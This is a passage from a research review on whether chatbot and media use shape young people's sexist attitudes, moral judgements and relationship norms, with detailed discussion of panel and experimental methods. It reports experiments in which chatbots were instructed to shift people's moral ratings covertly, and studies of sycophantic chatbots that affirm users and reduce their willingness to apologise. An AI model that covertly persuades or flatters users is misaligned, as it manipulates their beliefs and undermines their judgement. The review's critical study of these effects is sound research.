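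Arvidsson measured "relational AI use" with 12 statements, such as "I think of my AI as something like a companion or friend". It correlated at 0.44 with hostile sexism (open antagonism towards women), at 0.35 with a sense of entitlement, and at 0.27 with benevolent sexism (kinder in tone but patronising). Allowing for chance, the correlation with hostile sexism could plausibly be from about 0.36 to 0.52. If researchers divided the men into halves as in the television example, almost 65% of those higher in relational AI use would also be in the half higher in hostile sexism, compared with just over 35% of the others.

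This correlation is about four times the average for television, but the two are not really comparable. Television researchers usually ask how much people watch. Arvidsson's statements concern how a man regards his AI, so they measure something closer to an attitude than to exposure, and they do not measure what the AI has written to him. Hostile sexism is also a personal attitude, not a perceived norm.

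Arvidsson also put all three attitudes into a regression, which estimates how each one relates to AI use when the others stay the same. Together they accounted for a quarter of the variation in relational AI use, and each contributed independently. But the regression did not control for age, education, relationship history or anything else about the men's backgrounds. It also treated sexism as the predictor and AI use as the outcome, but that doesn't show which came first. The project's original outline, Laidlaw Scholars Network's *How Young Men Use AI for Emotional Support and Companionship*, listed four questions, none of them about sexism. Researchers who add questions along the way have more chances to find something by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a correlation this large among nearly 400 men.

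At least four other explanations are plausible, and Arvidsson discusses the first two. The first is that AI use may change attitudes. An AI companion rarely rejects or challenges its user and needs nothing in return, so a man who spends months with one may start to resent women for having needs of their own.

The same qualities could instead attract men who are already sexist. PsyPost's *Sexist men show a greater interest in robosexuality, study finds* describes research in which hostile sexism predicted men's interest in sexual relationships with robots. The participants responded to imaginary situations, so the robots can't have made them sexist. However, expressing interest in an imaginary robot is very different from talking to a chatbot every evening.

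A third factor could produce both the sexism and the AI use, such as rejection by women or the influence of online "manfluencers", men who give advice on masculinity and dating and are sometimes hostile to women. Dolan (2025), in *Rejected and radicalized?*, describes three Swedish studies by Emma Renström and Hanna Bäck. In a survey of 2,857 men, those who followed more manfluencers were more likely to see women as a means to an end, especially if they were young. In an experiment with 630 men aged 18 to 25, some read invented manfluencer posts that blamed feminism for men's problems, and others read neutral posts. The hostile posts increased misogyny among men who felt that women had rejected them. These findings support the link to sexism. The studies did not test whether rejection or manfluencers also lead men to treat AI as a companion, though that is plausible.

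Finally, the way people answer questionnaires may inflate both scores. A tendency to agree with almost any statement is probably not the main explanation here. Arvidsson also measured a more practical style of AI use, with statements such as "I do not have any particular attachment to a specific AI". Men who agreed with everything would score high on both AI scales, but the two scales correlated at −0.46.

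Differences in candour are harder to rule out. It is embarrassing to admit that a chatbot feels like a friend, that you hold hostile views of women, or that you think you deserve special treatment. A man who doesn't mind admitting one of these may not mind admitting the others. Some respondents may also have answered as a joke. The Czech researchers had to remove respondents who typed things like "red wine" where the form asked for a number. If 20 of Arvidsson's 401 men had given extreme answers for fun, and scored two standard deviations above the rest on both scales, they would have created a correlation of about 0.16 even if AI use and sexism were unrelated among everyone else.

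Each explanation predicts something different about evidence that Arvidsson did not have:

| Explanation | Future users' sexism before they start | Correlation after controlling for earlier rejection and subculture | Correlation when chat records replace questions about AI use | Sexism among men who get a companion by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use changes attitudes | Same as other men's | Remains | Remains | Rises |
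| Attitudes drive AI use | Higher | Remains | Remains | No change |
| A third factor drives both | Higher | Mostly disappears | Remains | No change |
| Answering style inflates both | Seems higher | Remains | Mostly disappears | No change |

Real results would probably be messier, since several explanations can be partly true. A sexist man might seek out an AI companion, and using it might make him more sexist. His score would then be high before he started and rise afterwards.

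The word "earlier" in the third column matters because AI use can also lead to rejection. If a man becomes so used to his AI companion that he behaves badly on dates and is rejected, controlling for that rejection would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. They should control for rejection that happened before he started using AI, which means either asking him to remember it or having questioned him at the time.

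### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Researchers can never measure every possible third factor. A sensitivity analysis instead asks how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain a correlation away. Suppose the factor correlates at *a* with AI use and at *b* with sexism. If the original correlation is *r*, controlling for the factor would leave

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

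This is zero when *a* × *b* equals *r*. A factor equally related to AI use and sexism would have to correlate with each at about 0.66 to fully explain Arvidsson's correlation of 0.44, since 0.66 × 0.66 is roughly 0.44. For television's average correlation of 0.107, about 0.33 would be enough. The table shows how much of each correlation would remain after accounting for weaker and stronger factors.

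| Hidden factor's correlation with both exposure and belief | What remains of television's 0.107 | What remains of Arvidsson's 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.25 |

A hidden factor that correlates at 0.3 with both variables would almost erase the television correlation but reduce Arvidsson's by only about an eighth. The dispute over Gerbner's controls mattered so much because an ordinary difference in income or neighbourhood could account for all of a correlation as small as the television one.

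The formula can also rule out some factors as the sole explanation. Loneliness correlated at 0.18 with relational AI use. To explain all of the 0.44 correlation, it would have to correlate with hostile sexism at 0.44 / 0.18, or about 2.4, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Loneliness could still explain part of it.

A factor linked to both chatbot use and a belief may still explain little of the connection between them. In the Czech survey, pupils with low self-esteem were more likely both to talk to AI as a friend (43% against 25%) and to think it could replace friends (23% against 11%). If equal numbers of pupils had high and low self-esteem, and talking to AI had no connection with the belief within each group, 18.6% of pupils who talk to AI as a friend would think it could replace friends, compared with 16.2% of those who don't. Self-esteem alone would therefore produce a gap of only 2.4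 percentage points, so it would explain very little of a 20-point gap in a survey.

But several modest factors can add up. Five unrelated factors that each correlate at 0.3 with both AI use and sexism would be enough to explain all of Arvidsson's correlation, because 5 × 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.45. Rejection, manfluencers, political views, time spent alone online and candour might together be enough, but in practice they would overlap, so the explanation would need more factors or stronger ones. Third factors are therefore a less likely explanation for the whole correlation than they were for television, but still a realistic one.

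A sensitivity analysis of this kind does not address reverse causation. If sexist men prefer AI companions, there is no hidden factor to find, and the correlation could remain after researchers control for everything they can think of. The same would be true of teenage boys, whom Arvidsson did not survey. To find out whether the attitude or the AI use came first, researchers have to survey the same people more than once.

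## Studies that follow the same people for months or years

In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, in rounds called waves. This lets them check whether boys who start using a companion chatbot already held more sexist views than other boys, and whether those views changed afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a panel study that tracks both adolescents' chatbot use and their social norms. But researchers have used panels for about twenty years to study how pornography and other sexual media affect teenagers, and they ran into most of the problems a chatbot panel would have.

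### Pornography and sexual attitudes

For *Adolescents' Exposure to Sexually Explicit Internet Material and Notions of Women*, Peter and Valkenburg (2009) surveyed Dutch 13- to 20-year-olds three times, six months apart. They asked how often participants had looked at online pornography in the previous six months and how far they agreed with five statements about women. One statement, "Unconsciously, girls always want to be persuaded to have sex", comes close to a belief about consent. The statements measured participants' own views, not what they thought their friends did or approved of.

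Peter and Valkenburg used a cross-lagged panel model to estimate whether pornography use at the first wave predicted beliefs at the last wave among teenagers who started with the same beliefs. The model also estimated whether beliefs predicted later use among teenagers who started with the same use. Among the 962 participants, the coefficient from use to beliefs was 0.15, meaning that for teenagers with the same initial beliefs, those whose use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the beliefs a year later. The coefficient from beliefs to use was 0.09, though this link was clear only for boys.

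A teenager who watched pornography once a week would score about 0.24 points higher, on a scale that goes up to 5, than a similar teenager who never watched it. The average score fell slightly over the year, from 2.60 to 2.54. If pornography had an effect, it may have slowed a decline in these beliefs rather than made them more common.

In *X-Rated*, Brown and L'Engle (2009) found similar links after following 967 young Americans who were 13.6 years old on average at the start. Boys who had seen more pornography had less progressive views of gender roles and more permissive sexual norms two years later, and were more likely to have sexually harassed someone. Among girls, Brown and L'Engle reported a link with gender-role attitudes but not with permissive norms or harassment.

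In *Adolescents’ use of sexually explicit Internet material and their sexual attitudes*, Doornwaard, Bickham and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,132 pupils in the Netherlands four times over 18 months. Boys who used more pornography went on to have more permissive attitudes, but their attitudes did not seem to influence how much they used. Girls used little pornography throughout, and their use did not predict their attitudes.

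The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In two Croatian panels, *Associations between adolescents’ use of sexually explicit material and risky sexual behavior* found no significant link between pornography and having several partners or unprotected sex. It cites a Canadian study that did find a link with having several partners, but that study followed teenagers into their late teens and early twenties. Overall, the panels suggest that pornography has a small effect on boys' attitudes, provided the researchers adequately accounted for other differences between the teenagers.

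### A link that disappeared after matching

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns films, television, music and magazines. For *Sexy media matter* (2006), Brown, L'Engle and colleagues interviewed 1,017 Black and white adolescents from 14 schools in North Carolina at ages 12 to 14, and again two years later. They measured exposure by combining how often each teenager used particular shows, films, albums and magazines with how much sexual content these contained. White teenagers in the top fifth for exposure were 2.2 times more likely to have had sex by the second interview than those in the bottom fifth, after the researchers controlled for earlier sexual behaviour and other factors. Among Black teenagers, the link was not significant after controls, which included parents' disapproval of teenage sex and how permissive the teenagers thought their friends' norms were.

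In 2011 the psychologists Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan reanalysed these data with propensity-score matching. Researchers using this method estimate from teenagers' backgrounds how likely each was to have high exposure to sexual media, then compare teenagers who had high exposure with others who were about as likely to have it but didn't. They might compare two girls who each had a 70% chance of high exposure, given their age, family and earlier behaviour, but only one of whom watched a lot of sexual content. After matching, Steinberg and Monahan found no link between sexual media and starting to have sex.

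Brown (2011), in *The Media Do Matter*, replied that Steinberg and Monahan's reanalysis fell short of accepted standards for propensity score matching and did not undermine the original conclusion. Collins, Martino and Elliott (2011), in *Propensity Scoring and the Relationship Between Sexual Media and Adolescent Sexual Behavior*, objected that matching is not necessarily more accurate than the usual statistical controls. They particularly criticised Steinberg and Monahan for not also controlling for background factors after matching. When researchers applied propensity scores to a second American panel, two of the three links between sexual media and sexual outcomes shrank modestly and the third did not shrink.

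A later meta-analysis gave more support to the sceptics. According to an article in The Conversation, it excluded pornography and found no meaningful correlation between teenagers' sexual behaviour and sexual content in film and television after controlling for factors such as family, personality and gender.

Neither side could match or control for unmeasured factors. The original controls may also have removed part of a real effect, because sexual media could already have changed how permissive teenagers thought their friends were. A chatbot study should therefore, where possible, measure perceived norms before chatbot use begins.

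### What chatbot panels have measured

Psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), one of the longest panel studies of chatbot use. The participants were 40 years old on average, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, 26–30% said they had used a chatbot for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions, in the previous four months.

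Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social chatbot use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months later, and people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more afterwards. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

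In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the mixed results to social connection being a more stable trait and therefore harder to shift. That is plausible, but a significant result on only one measure does not prove that chatbots affect the two differently. Folk and Dunn also call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their panel did not test norms, but one that did could produce similarly mixed results if perceived norms change faster than personal attitudes.

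In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and heavier use at follow-up was associated with less in-person time with other people and lower well-being. This fits the theory that chatbots displace human contact, but Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only at the second wave, so lonely people may have turned to chatbots because they already had less company. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. There was an indirect link through continued use, but it meant that people one standard deviation higher in initial use were only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being.

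Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, followed 3,843 Chinese pupils, aged 13 on average, surveying them in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. Depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08, but dependence did not predict later depression or anxiety. ChatGPT had not come out at the time of the first survey, so the pupils would mostly have known voice assistants and older chatbots. The result is therefore weak evidence about conversations with current chatbots.

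None of these panels measured descriptive norms, injunctive norms or consent beliefs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in higher education three times for *Learning-centred use of generative AI and later academic functioning*, but asked about their studies. The reviews suggest that few adolescent panels of any kind exist. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, published in September 2026, describes the research as mostly one-off surveys, case reports and self-reported data. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, published a month earlier, called for studies that follow young chatbot users over time.

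### Comparing people with themselves

In a panel that compares heavy users with light users, a lasting difference between them can still look like an effect of chatbot use. Suppose that 60% of the variation in both chatbot use and a belief is permanent, and the rest is random from one wave to the next. Suppose also that neither influences the other, but people's permanent levels of the two correlate at 0.5, perhaps because of their families. An ordinary cross-lagged model would still give a coefficient of about 0.13 in each direction, because one survey is an imperfect measure of someone's permanent belief and her chatbot use provides further information about it.

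Peter and Valkenburg's data show signs of such permanent differences. Their participants' beliefs correlated at 0.59 between the first two waves and 0.66 between the last two. If beliefs at each wave depended only on beliefs six months earlier, the correlation over the full year would be 0.59 × 0.66, or about 0.39. Allowing for the scale's imperfect reliability raises the expected correlation to about 0.49, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Their model did not separate permanent differences from changes over time, though the effect they found may still be real.

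The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model tries to do this. It divides each score into a group average, a stable personal level (the "random intercept") and a temporary deviation:

use at wave *t* = average use at wave *t* + personal level of use + *u*ₜ

belief at wave *t* = average belief at wave *t* + personal level of belief + *b*ₜ

Here *u*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the deviations, meaning how far someone is from what would be usual for her at that wave. The model then uses the deviations at one wave to predict those at the next:

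*b*ₜ₊₁ = *p* × *b*ₜ + *q* × *u*ₜ + chance

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *r* × *u*ₜ + *s* × *b*ₜ + chance

The numbers *p* and *r* measure how far deviations persist. The effect of interest is *q*, which measures whether people's beliefs rise above their usual level after a period of unusually heavy chatbot use. If *s* is above zero, a change in belief leads to more chatbot use. Researchers need at least three waves of data to estimate the model, so they couldn't use it with the two-wave panels of Character.AI users and Chinese pupils.

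Suppose the 14-year-old reports how many conversations about relationships she has with a chatbot each month, and rates how acceptable phone-checking is from 0 to 100. The table splits her hypothetical answers into their parts.

| | October | February | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Her conversations a month** | **5** | **12** | **7** |
| Average for all students | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Her stable difference from the average | +3 | +3 | +3 |
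| Her temporary deviation (*u*) | −2 | +4 | −2 |
| **Her acceptability rating** | **35** | **36** | **40** |
| Average for all students | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Her stable difference from the average | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Her temporary deviation (*b*) | −1 | −1 | +2 |

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose *p* is zero, *q* is 0.5 and there is no random variation. In October she had two fewer conversations than usual for her, so her rating in February should be 0.5 × −2, or one point below her usual level. In February she had four more than usual, so her rating in June should be two points above her usual level. Both predictions match the table. Her rating rose by five points between October and June, but two of those points were part of a general change among students.

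Researchers estimate *q* from everyone in the panel, because one girl's answers aren't enough to establish it. Strict parents, a religious upbringing or a generally trusting personality can't explain the result if their influence on her stays the same throughout the study, because that influence is part of her stable level. A new boyfriend could still explain it, since he might lead her both to ask a chatbot more questions and to change her mind about phones.

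### How the model can miss a slow influence

Removing stable differences can also remove the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose a boy has used a companion chatbot heavily since he was 12, and by 14 it has made him consistently more tolerant of persistence after a refusal. If the panel starts when he is 14, the model will count both his heavy use and his tolerance as stable differences and remove them, as it does the effects of his upbringing, even though the chatbot caused the tolerance.

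The same problem can occur while the influence is still going on. In this invented example, heavy users' acceptability ratings rise steadily and light users' ratings stay the same:

| | October | February | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users: conversations a month | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Heavy users: acceptability rating | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| Light users: conversations a month | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Light users: acceptability rating | 40 | 40 | 40 |

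If everyone's chatbot use stayed at its usual level, *u* would be zero for everyone at every wave and couldn't predict anything. Real use varies more than this, but the model would then estimate what happens after an unusually busy month, rather than what years of steady use do. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots have no slow effect on norms.

A growth-curve model is better suited to steady change. It gives each person a starting point and a rate of change:

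belief at wave *t* = starting point + rate of change × *t* + chance

Researchers can then test whether heavier users' ratings change faster. In the example, heavy users' ratings rise by two points per wave while light users' ratings stay the same, so the model would detect the difference. If the panel began only after heavy users' ratings had levelled off, even this model would show no difference between the two groups' rates of change. A panel on chatbots should therefore start before most participants use them much, which may mean surveying children of 10 or 11.

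However, a growth-curve model compares different people again, which brings back the problem of confounding. For example, teenagers who start dating early may talk to chatbots more and also change their views faster. Researchers can control for dating only if they ask about it.

Researchers can learn more by using both kinds of model, as Doornwaard and colleagues did in a study of pornography. Their growth-curve analysis showed that boys' use and permissive attitudes rose over the same 18 months, and their cross-lagged analysis suggested that use came first. Researchers can also combine the two in a single model, as *Trajectories of adolescent media use and their psychosocial correlates* does with four waves of data from 14,798 American adolescents. That study concerned media use and psychological symptoms, but the same approach could work for chatbots and norms. If beliefs changed faster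 among steady heavy users, and also shifted after periods when individuals used chatbots more than usual, any explanation based on confounding would have to account for both patterns.

### How far apart the waves should be

Researchers usually choose the interval between surveys for practical reasons, but it can determine what they find. If half of a conversation's effect faded each month, about 6% would remain after four months and almost nothing after a year. An annual survey would miss such an effect unless new conversations kept renewing it. If the effects build up slowly, the change from one month to the next might be too small to measure, and a longer interval would work better.

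Questions about exposure should also cover the whole interval between surveys. Peter and Valkenburg surveyed participants every six months and asked about the previous six months. If they had asked only about the past week, they would have missed a teenager who watched a lot of pornography between surveys but little in the week before each one. But people remember a week better than six months.

A sensible compromise for a study of chatbots and norms would be to record chatbot use continuously or ask about it briefly every week, but ask about norms only three or four times a year. Students who answered the same questions about phone-checking every week might start repeating their earlier answers, or come to think phone-checking is common because adults keep asking about it.

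### Growing up, dropping out and new versions

As the teenagers in Doornwaard and colleagues' panel grew older, boys' attitudes became more permissive and girls' became less so. If researchers had followed only boys who used a chatbot, they might have attributed to the chatbot a change that was happening to boys generally. Subtracting a group average helps, but a single average for boys and girls would hide the opposite trends. Researchers also have to allow for teenagers interpreting the questions differently as they age.

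Events in teenagers' lives are harder to account for because they happen at different times for different teenagers. Folk and Dunn asked participants about breakups, new relationships and house moves. Hedrih reports that a breakup tended to precede a loss of social connection but not an increase in chatbot use, so breakups are an unlikely explanation for a link between chatbot use and lost connection. Researchers who follow a panel of adolescents should ask them about the same kinds of events, as well as lessons on consent and changes of school.

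Many participants also leave before a panel ends. Only 1,052 of the 2,341 people in Peter and Valkenburg's first wave completed all three. Boys and younger adolescents were more likely to leave, and so were people who agreed more strongly with the statements about women, even after allowing for age and gender. In the Character.AI panel, 37% of participants came back. The most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return.

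Zhang and colleagues estimated from the first survey how likely each participant was to return, and adjusted their results accordingly. This adjustment can't fully correct for changes that happened after the first survey. Suppose chatbots raise the acceptability rating of 100 out of 1,000 students by 10 points and have no effect on the others. The true average effect is then one point. If only 20 of those 100 return, and 450 of the other 900 do, the average effect among those who return will be about 0.4 points. Researchers therefore need to recruit many more people than they will analyse, and to pay particular attention to keeping heavy users.

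Chatbots can also change between waves. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's records of updates and couldn't tell whether any had affected their results. An hour on the same app may involve quite different advice about refusals in October than in June. Researchers could track these changes by repeating the same audit of popular chatbots at every wave and recording which app and, where possible, which version each participant used. If an update makes a chatbot more cautious, they can then compare beliefs before and after it instead of averaging across both versions.

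### Effects on individual teenagers

Even a well-designed panel usually estimates one value of *q* for everybody, but researchers who suspect that people respond differently can estimate a separate value for each person. Valkenburg and her colleagues did this for social media by questioning Dutch teenagers several times a day for three weeks. In their 2021 analysis, social media had little or no effect on self-esteem for 88% of the teenagers, a negative effect for 8% and a positive effect for 4%.

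People may differ in how they respond to chatbots, too. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Some users seemed to gain confidence, but others risked becoming more isolated. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, they couldn't observe how anyone changed in response to a chatbot.

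Estimating how chatbot use affects an individual teenager takes a lot of data from that teenager. With 40 weekly reports, a correlation between her chatbot use and her beliefs would need to be above about 0.3 to stand out from chance. Even if chatbots affected nobody, about 10 out of 200 students would appear to respond in one direction or the other, so researchers would need to check whether the same students responded in the same way the following term. Norms also change more slowly than self-esteem, so three weeks of frequent questions would probably not be enough, but few teenagers would keep answering for a whole year.

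## Experiments with one or a few conversations

Panel participants choose their own chatbots, so heavy users may always differ from light users in some way that nobody measured. In an experiment, the researchers decide who talks to which chatbot. Most such experiments last only a session or two, which is too short to show what a year of conversations does. But they can show whether a conversation can change a moral judgement, and whether the change lasts a couple of weeks. Nearly all have tested adults.

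### A chatbot with instructions to change people's minds

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested 53 people, aged 23 on average, recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. In another, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful.

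After rating each scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four of the eight conversations, they discussed the scenario with a chatbot that the researchers had told to shift the participant's rating without revealing this aim. In the other four, they talked to a different chatbot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios once more.

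The persuasive chatbot's instructions depended on the first rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by mentioning the pressure the person was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot stressed the harm and the neglected duties. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
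| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved significantly in both directions and had not returned to their starting points after two weeks. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants didn't notice the influence, but the evidence is indirect.

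The chatbot had much less effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the people in the scenarios. Overall, their punishment ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but this effect had disappeared two weeks later. Someone might therefore come to see a teacher who hits a pupil's hand with a ruler as less immoral and still want the teacher punished just as severely. This matters because norms depend partly on people's willingness to penalise those who break them.

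### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Regression to the mean would move extreme ratings the same way, because they are partly due to chance, such as someone's mood that day. If ratings on two occasions correlate at *r*, the expected second rating is

average rating + *r* × (first rating − average rating)

If the average is 6 and *r* is 0.7, scenarios that people first rated at 7.48 would average about 7.04 the second time, a fall of 0.44. Those first rated at 3.19 would average about 4.03, a rise of 0.84. In the experiment, the high ratings fell by 0.67 and the low ones rose by 1.48 over the two weeks, so on these assumptions regression to the mean would explain about two-thirds of the fall and more than half of the rise.

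Teng and colleagues say their supplementary analyses rule out this explanation. They looked at the neutral-conversation scenarios with high or low first ratings, which should regress in the same way as the discussed scenarios. Ratings of these scenarios did not change significantly over the five minutes, whereas ratings of the discussed scenarios did, which is good evidence of an immediate effect.

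The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, high ratings in the neutral condition also fell, as expected from regression to the mean. Ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the difference between the two conditions shrank. Teng and colleagues do not report the most useful test, a comparison of the change from the first rating to the last in both conditions.

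Their overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. For the persuasive conversations, it counts movement in the chatbot's intended direction as success, and that direction is usually towards the middle of the scale. For the neutral ones, it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so regression to the mean from the two ends of the scale tends to cancel out. The persuasive chatbot could therefore score higher even if it had persuaded nobody.

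The chatbot's arguments may not have caused the immediate effect either. Participants spent five minutes thinking about the scenario in one condition and about pets in the other. Talking through why a manager might promote a relative could make people's views more moderate whatever the chatbot says. A third chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking sides would have tested this.

Teng and colleagues also report that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but their own statistics don't support this. When the same people give ratings twice, researchers often calculate *d* by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. In the stricter condition the average rating rose by 1.25 at first, and the reported *d* is 1.576. The reported significance level fits a *d* of only about 0.79, which is 1.25 / 1.576. The published figure therefore appears to be the standard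 deviation itself. The same correction works for the other figures, all of which come from the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions:

| | Reported *d*, right after | Reported *d*, two weeks later | Corrected *d*, right after | Corrected *d*, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter view | 1.576 | 2.269 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| More lenient view | 0.735 | 1.038 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The corrected effects are still substantial, but they shrank slightly, while the spread in participants' changes was larger after two weeks. The overall persuasion measure has the same problem. Its reported *d* rises from 0.181 to 0.413, but dividing the *t* statistics by the square root of the number of participants gives a drop from 0.49 to 0.31.

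### Choosing the direction at random

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, randomly assigned each participant to one of two chatbots, one programmed to reason from moral rules and the other from consequences. This design largely avoids the problem of regression to the mean, which should affect both groups equally and so can't explain a difference between them. Both groups also discussed the same moral questions, so discussion alone can't explain a difference either.

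The 124 adults who completed the study, with an average age of 32, judged 20 dilemmas about harmful actions. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone. In ten of the dilemmas the harm would bring a greater benefit, so rules and consequences point to different answers. In the other ten the benefit is too small to justify the harm on either view. The researchers used both sets to calculate two separate scores:

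concern for consequences = share of harmful actions rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

concern for rules = share rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − concern for consequences)

For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten actions with a small benefit and four of the ten with a large benefit scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for consequences and 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 for rules. If a chatbot persuades her to reject seven of the ten actions with a large benefit, her scores become 0.2 and about 0.88.

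Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher for rules than the other group (*d* = 0.90), and those who had talked to the consequence-based one scored higher for consequences (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later the first difference had shrunk by about 40%, to 0.53, and the second by about a quarter, to 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues call this only slight decay. If the differences kept shrinking at the same rates, they would be about 0.06 and 0.22 ten weeks after the conversations.

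This is stronger evidence than Teng and colleagues' that a chatbot's influence can last two weeks. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered the chatbot's arguments about those cases without adopting a more general principle.

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues looked for wider effects by asking 274 American adults about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on how much they cared about rules than people who had judged the dilemmas without a chatbot (*d* = 0.77), and people with higher scores tended to support most of the policies less. The consequence-based chatbot also shifted people's moral scores, but the researchers found no such link to policy views. The experiment randomly assigned the chatbots, but not how strongly each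 person came to care about rules, so confounding could still explain part of the link between those scores and policy views.

Neither team measured descriptive or injunctive norms. Their participants gave personal moral judgements, mostly about situations far from a teenager's first relationship.

### Affirmation after an argument

The experiments closest to the 14-year-old's questions about her boyfriend are about sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users thought the writer had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

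They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot that affirmed what they had done about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the others to one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The reported confidence intervals imply effect sizes of roughly 0.6 and 0.3.

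In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair. Vignettes may therefore exaggerate how much a chatbot influences people's views of their own lives.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They say neutral replies were hard to use because people often took them as approval. In the live conversations, the average ratings for being in the right were about 5.2 with the affirming chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. If people who had talked to neither would have averaged 4.7, affirmation and criticism would each account for half of the difference.

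Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a paper mainly about a three-week trial. They designed it to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removed any affirming language from its replies. In a separate test with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at considering that person's perspective. If about half of the participants talked to each chatbot, the margin of error for *d* would be about ±0.12, so the test would probably have detected a moderate effect.

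The two results don't necessarily conflict. Cheng and Lee worked on both papers, but the two teams measured different beliefs, and someone can become surer that she was right without blaming the other person more. The difference in comparison chatbots may matter even more, since a disapproving chatbot probably makes some people reconsider and a neutral one may not. For an adolescent, the relevant comparison depends on whom she would otherwise have asked. A blunt older sister is more like the disapproving chatbot, while a tactful school counsellor is more like the neutral one.

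Someone can also feel right about one incident without changing their view of how people should generally behave. The 14-year-old might come away convinced that she had good reason to look through her boyfriend's phone on Saturday, but still think that people generally shouldn't. Researchers would need to ask about both, and neither team reports doing so.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A chatbot can also influence people while it helps them write, for instance when a teenager asks for help with a message to her boyfriend. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

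*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by members of the same team, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in education, and an assistant suggested phrases that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who had written alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

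Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and the list influenced them less than the suggestions influenced people who saw them while typing. This resembles the comparison between playing a part in a dialogue and only reading it, and it gives some support to the idea that taking part adds to the effect of the information. But the suggestions also presented the arguments while people were forming their own, so timing could explain the difference equally well.

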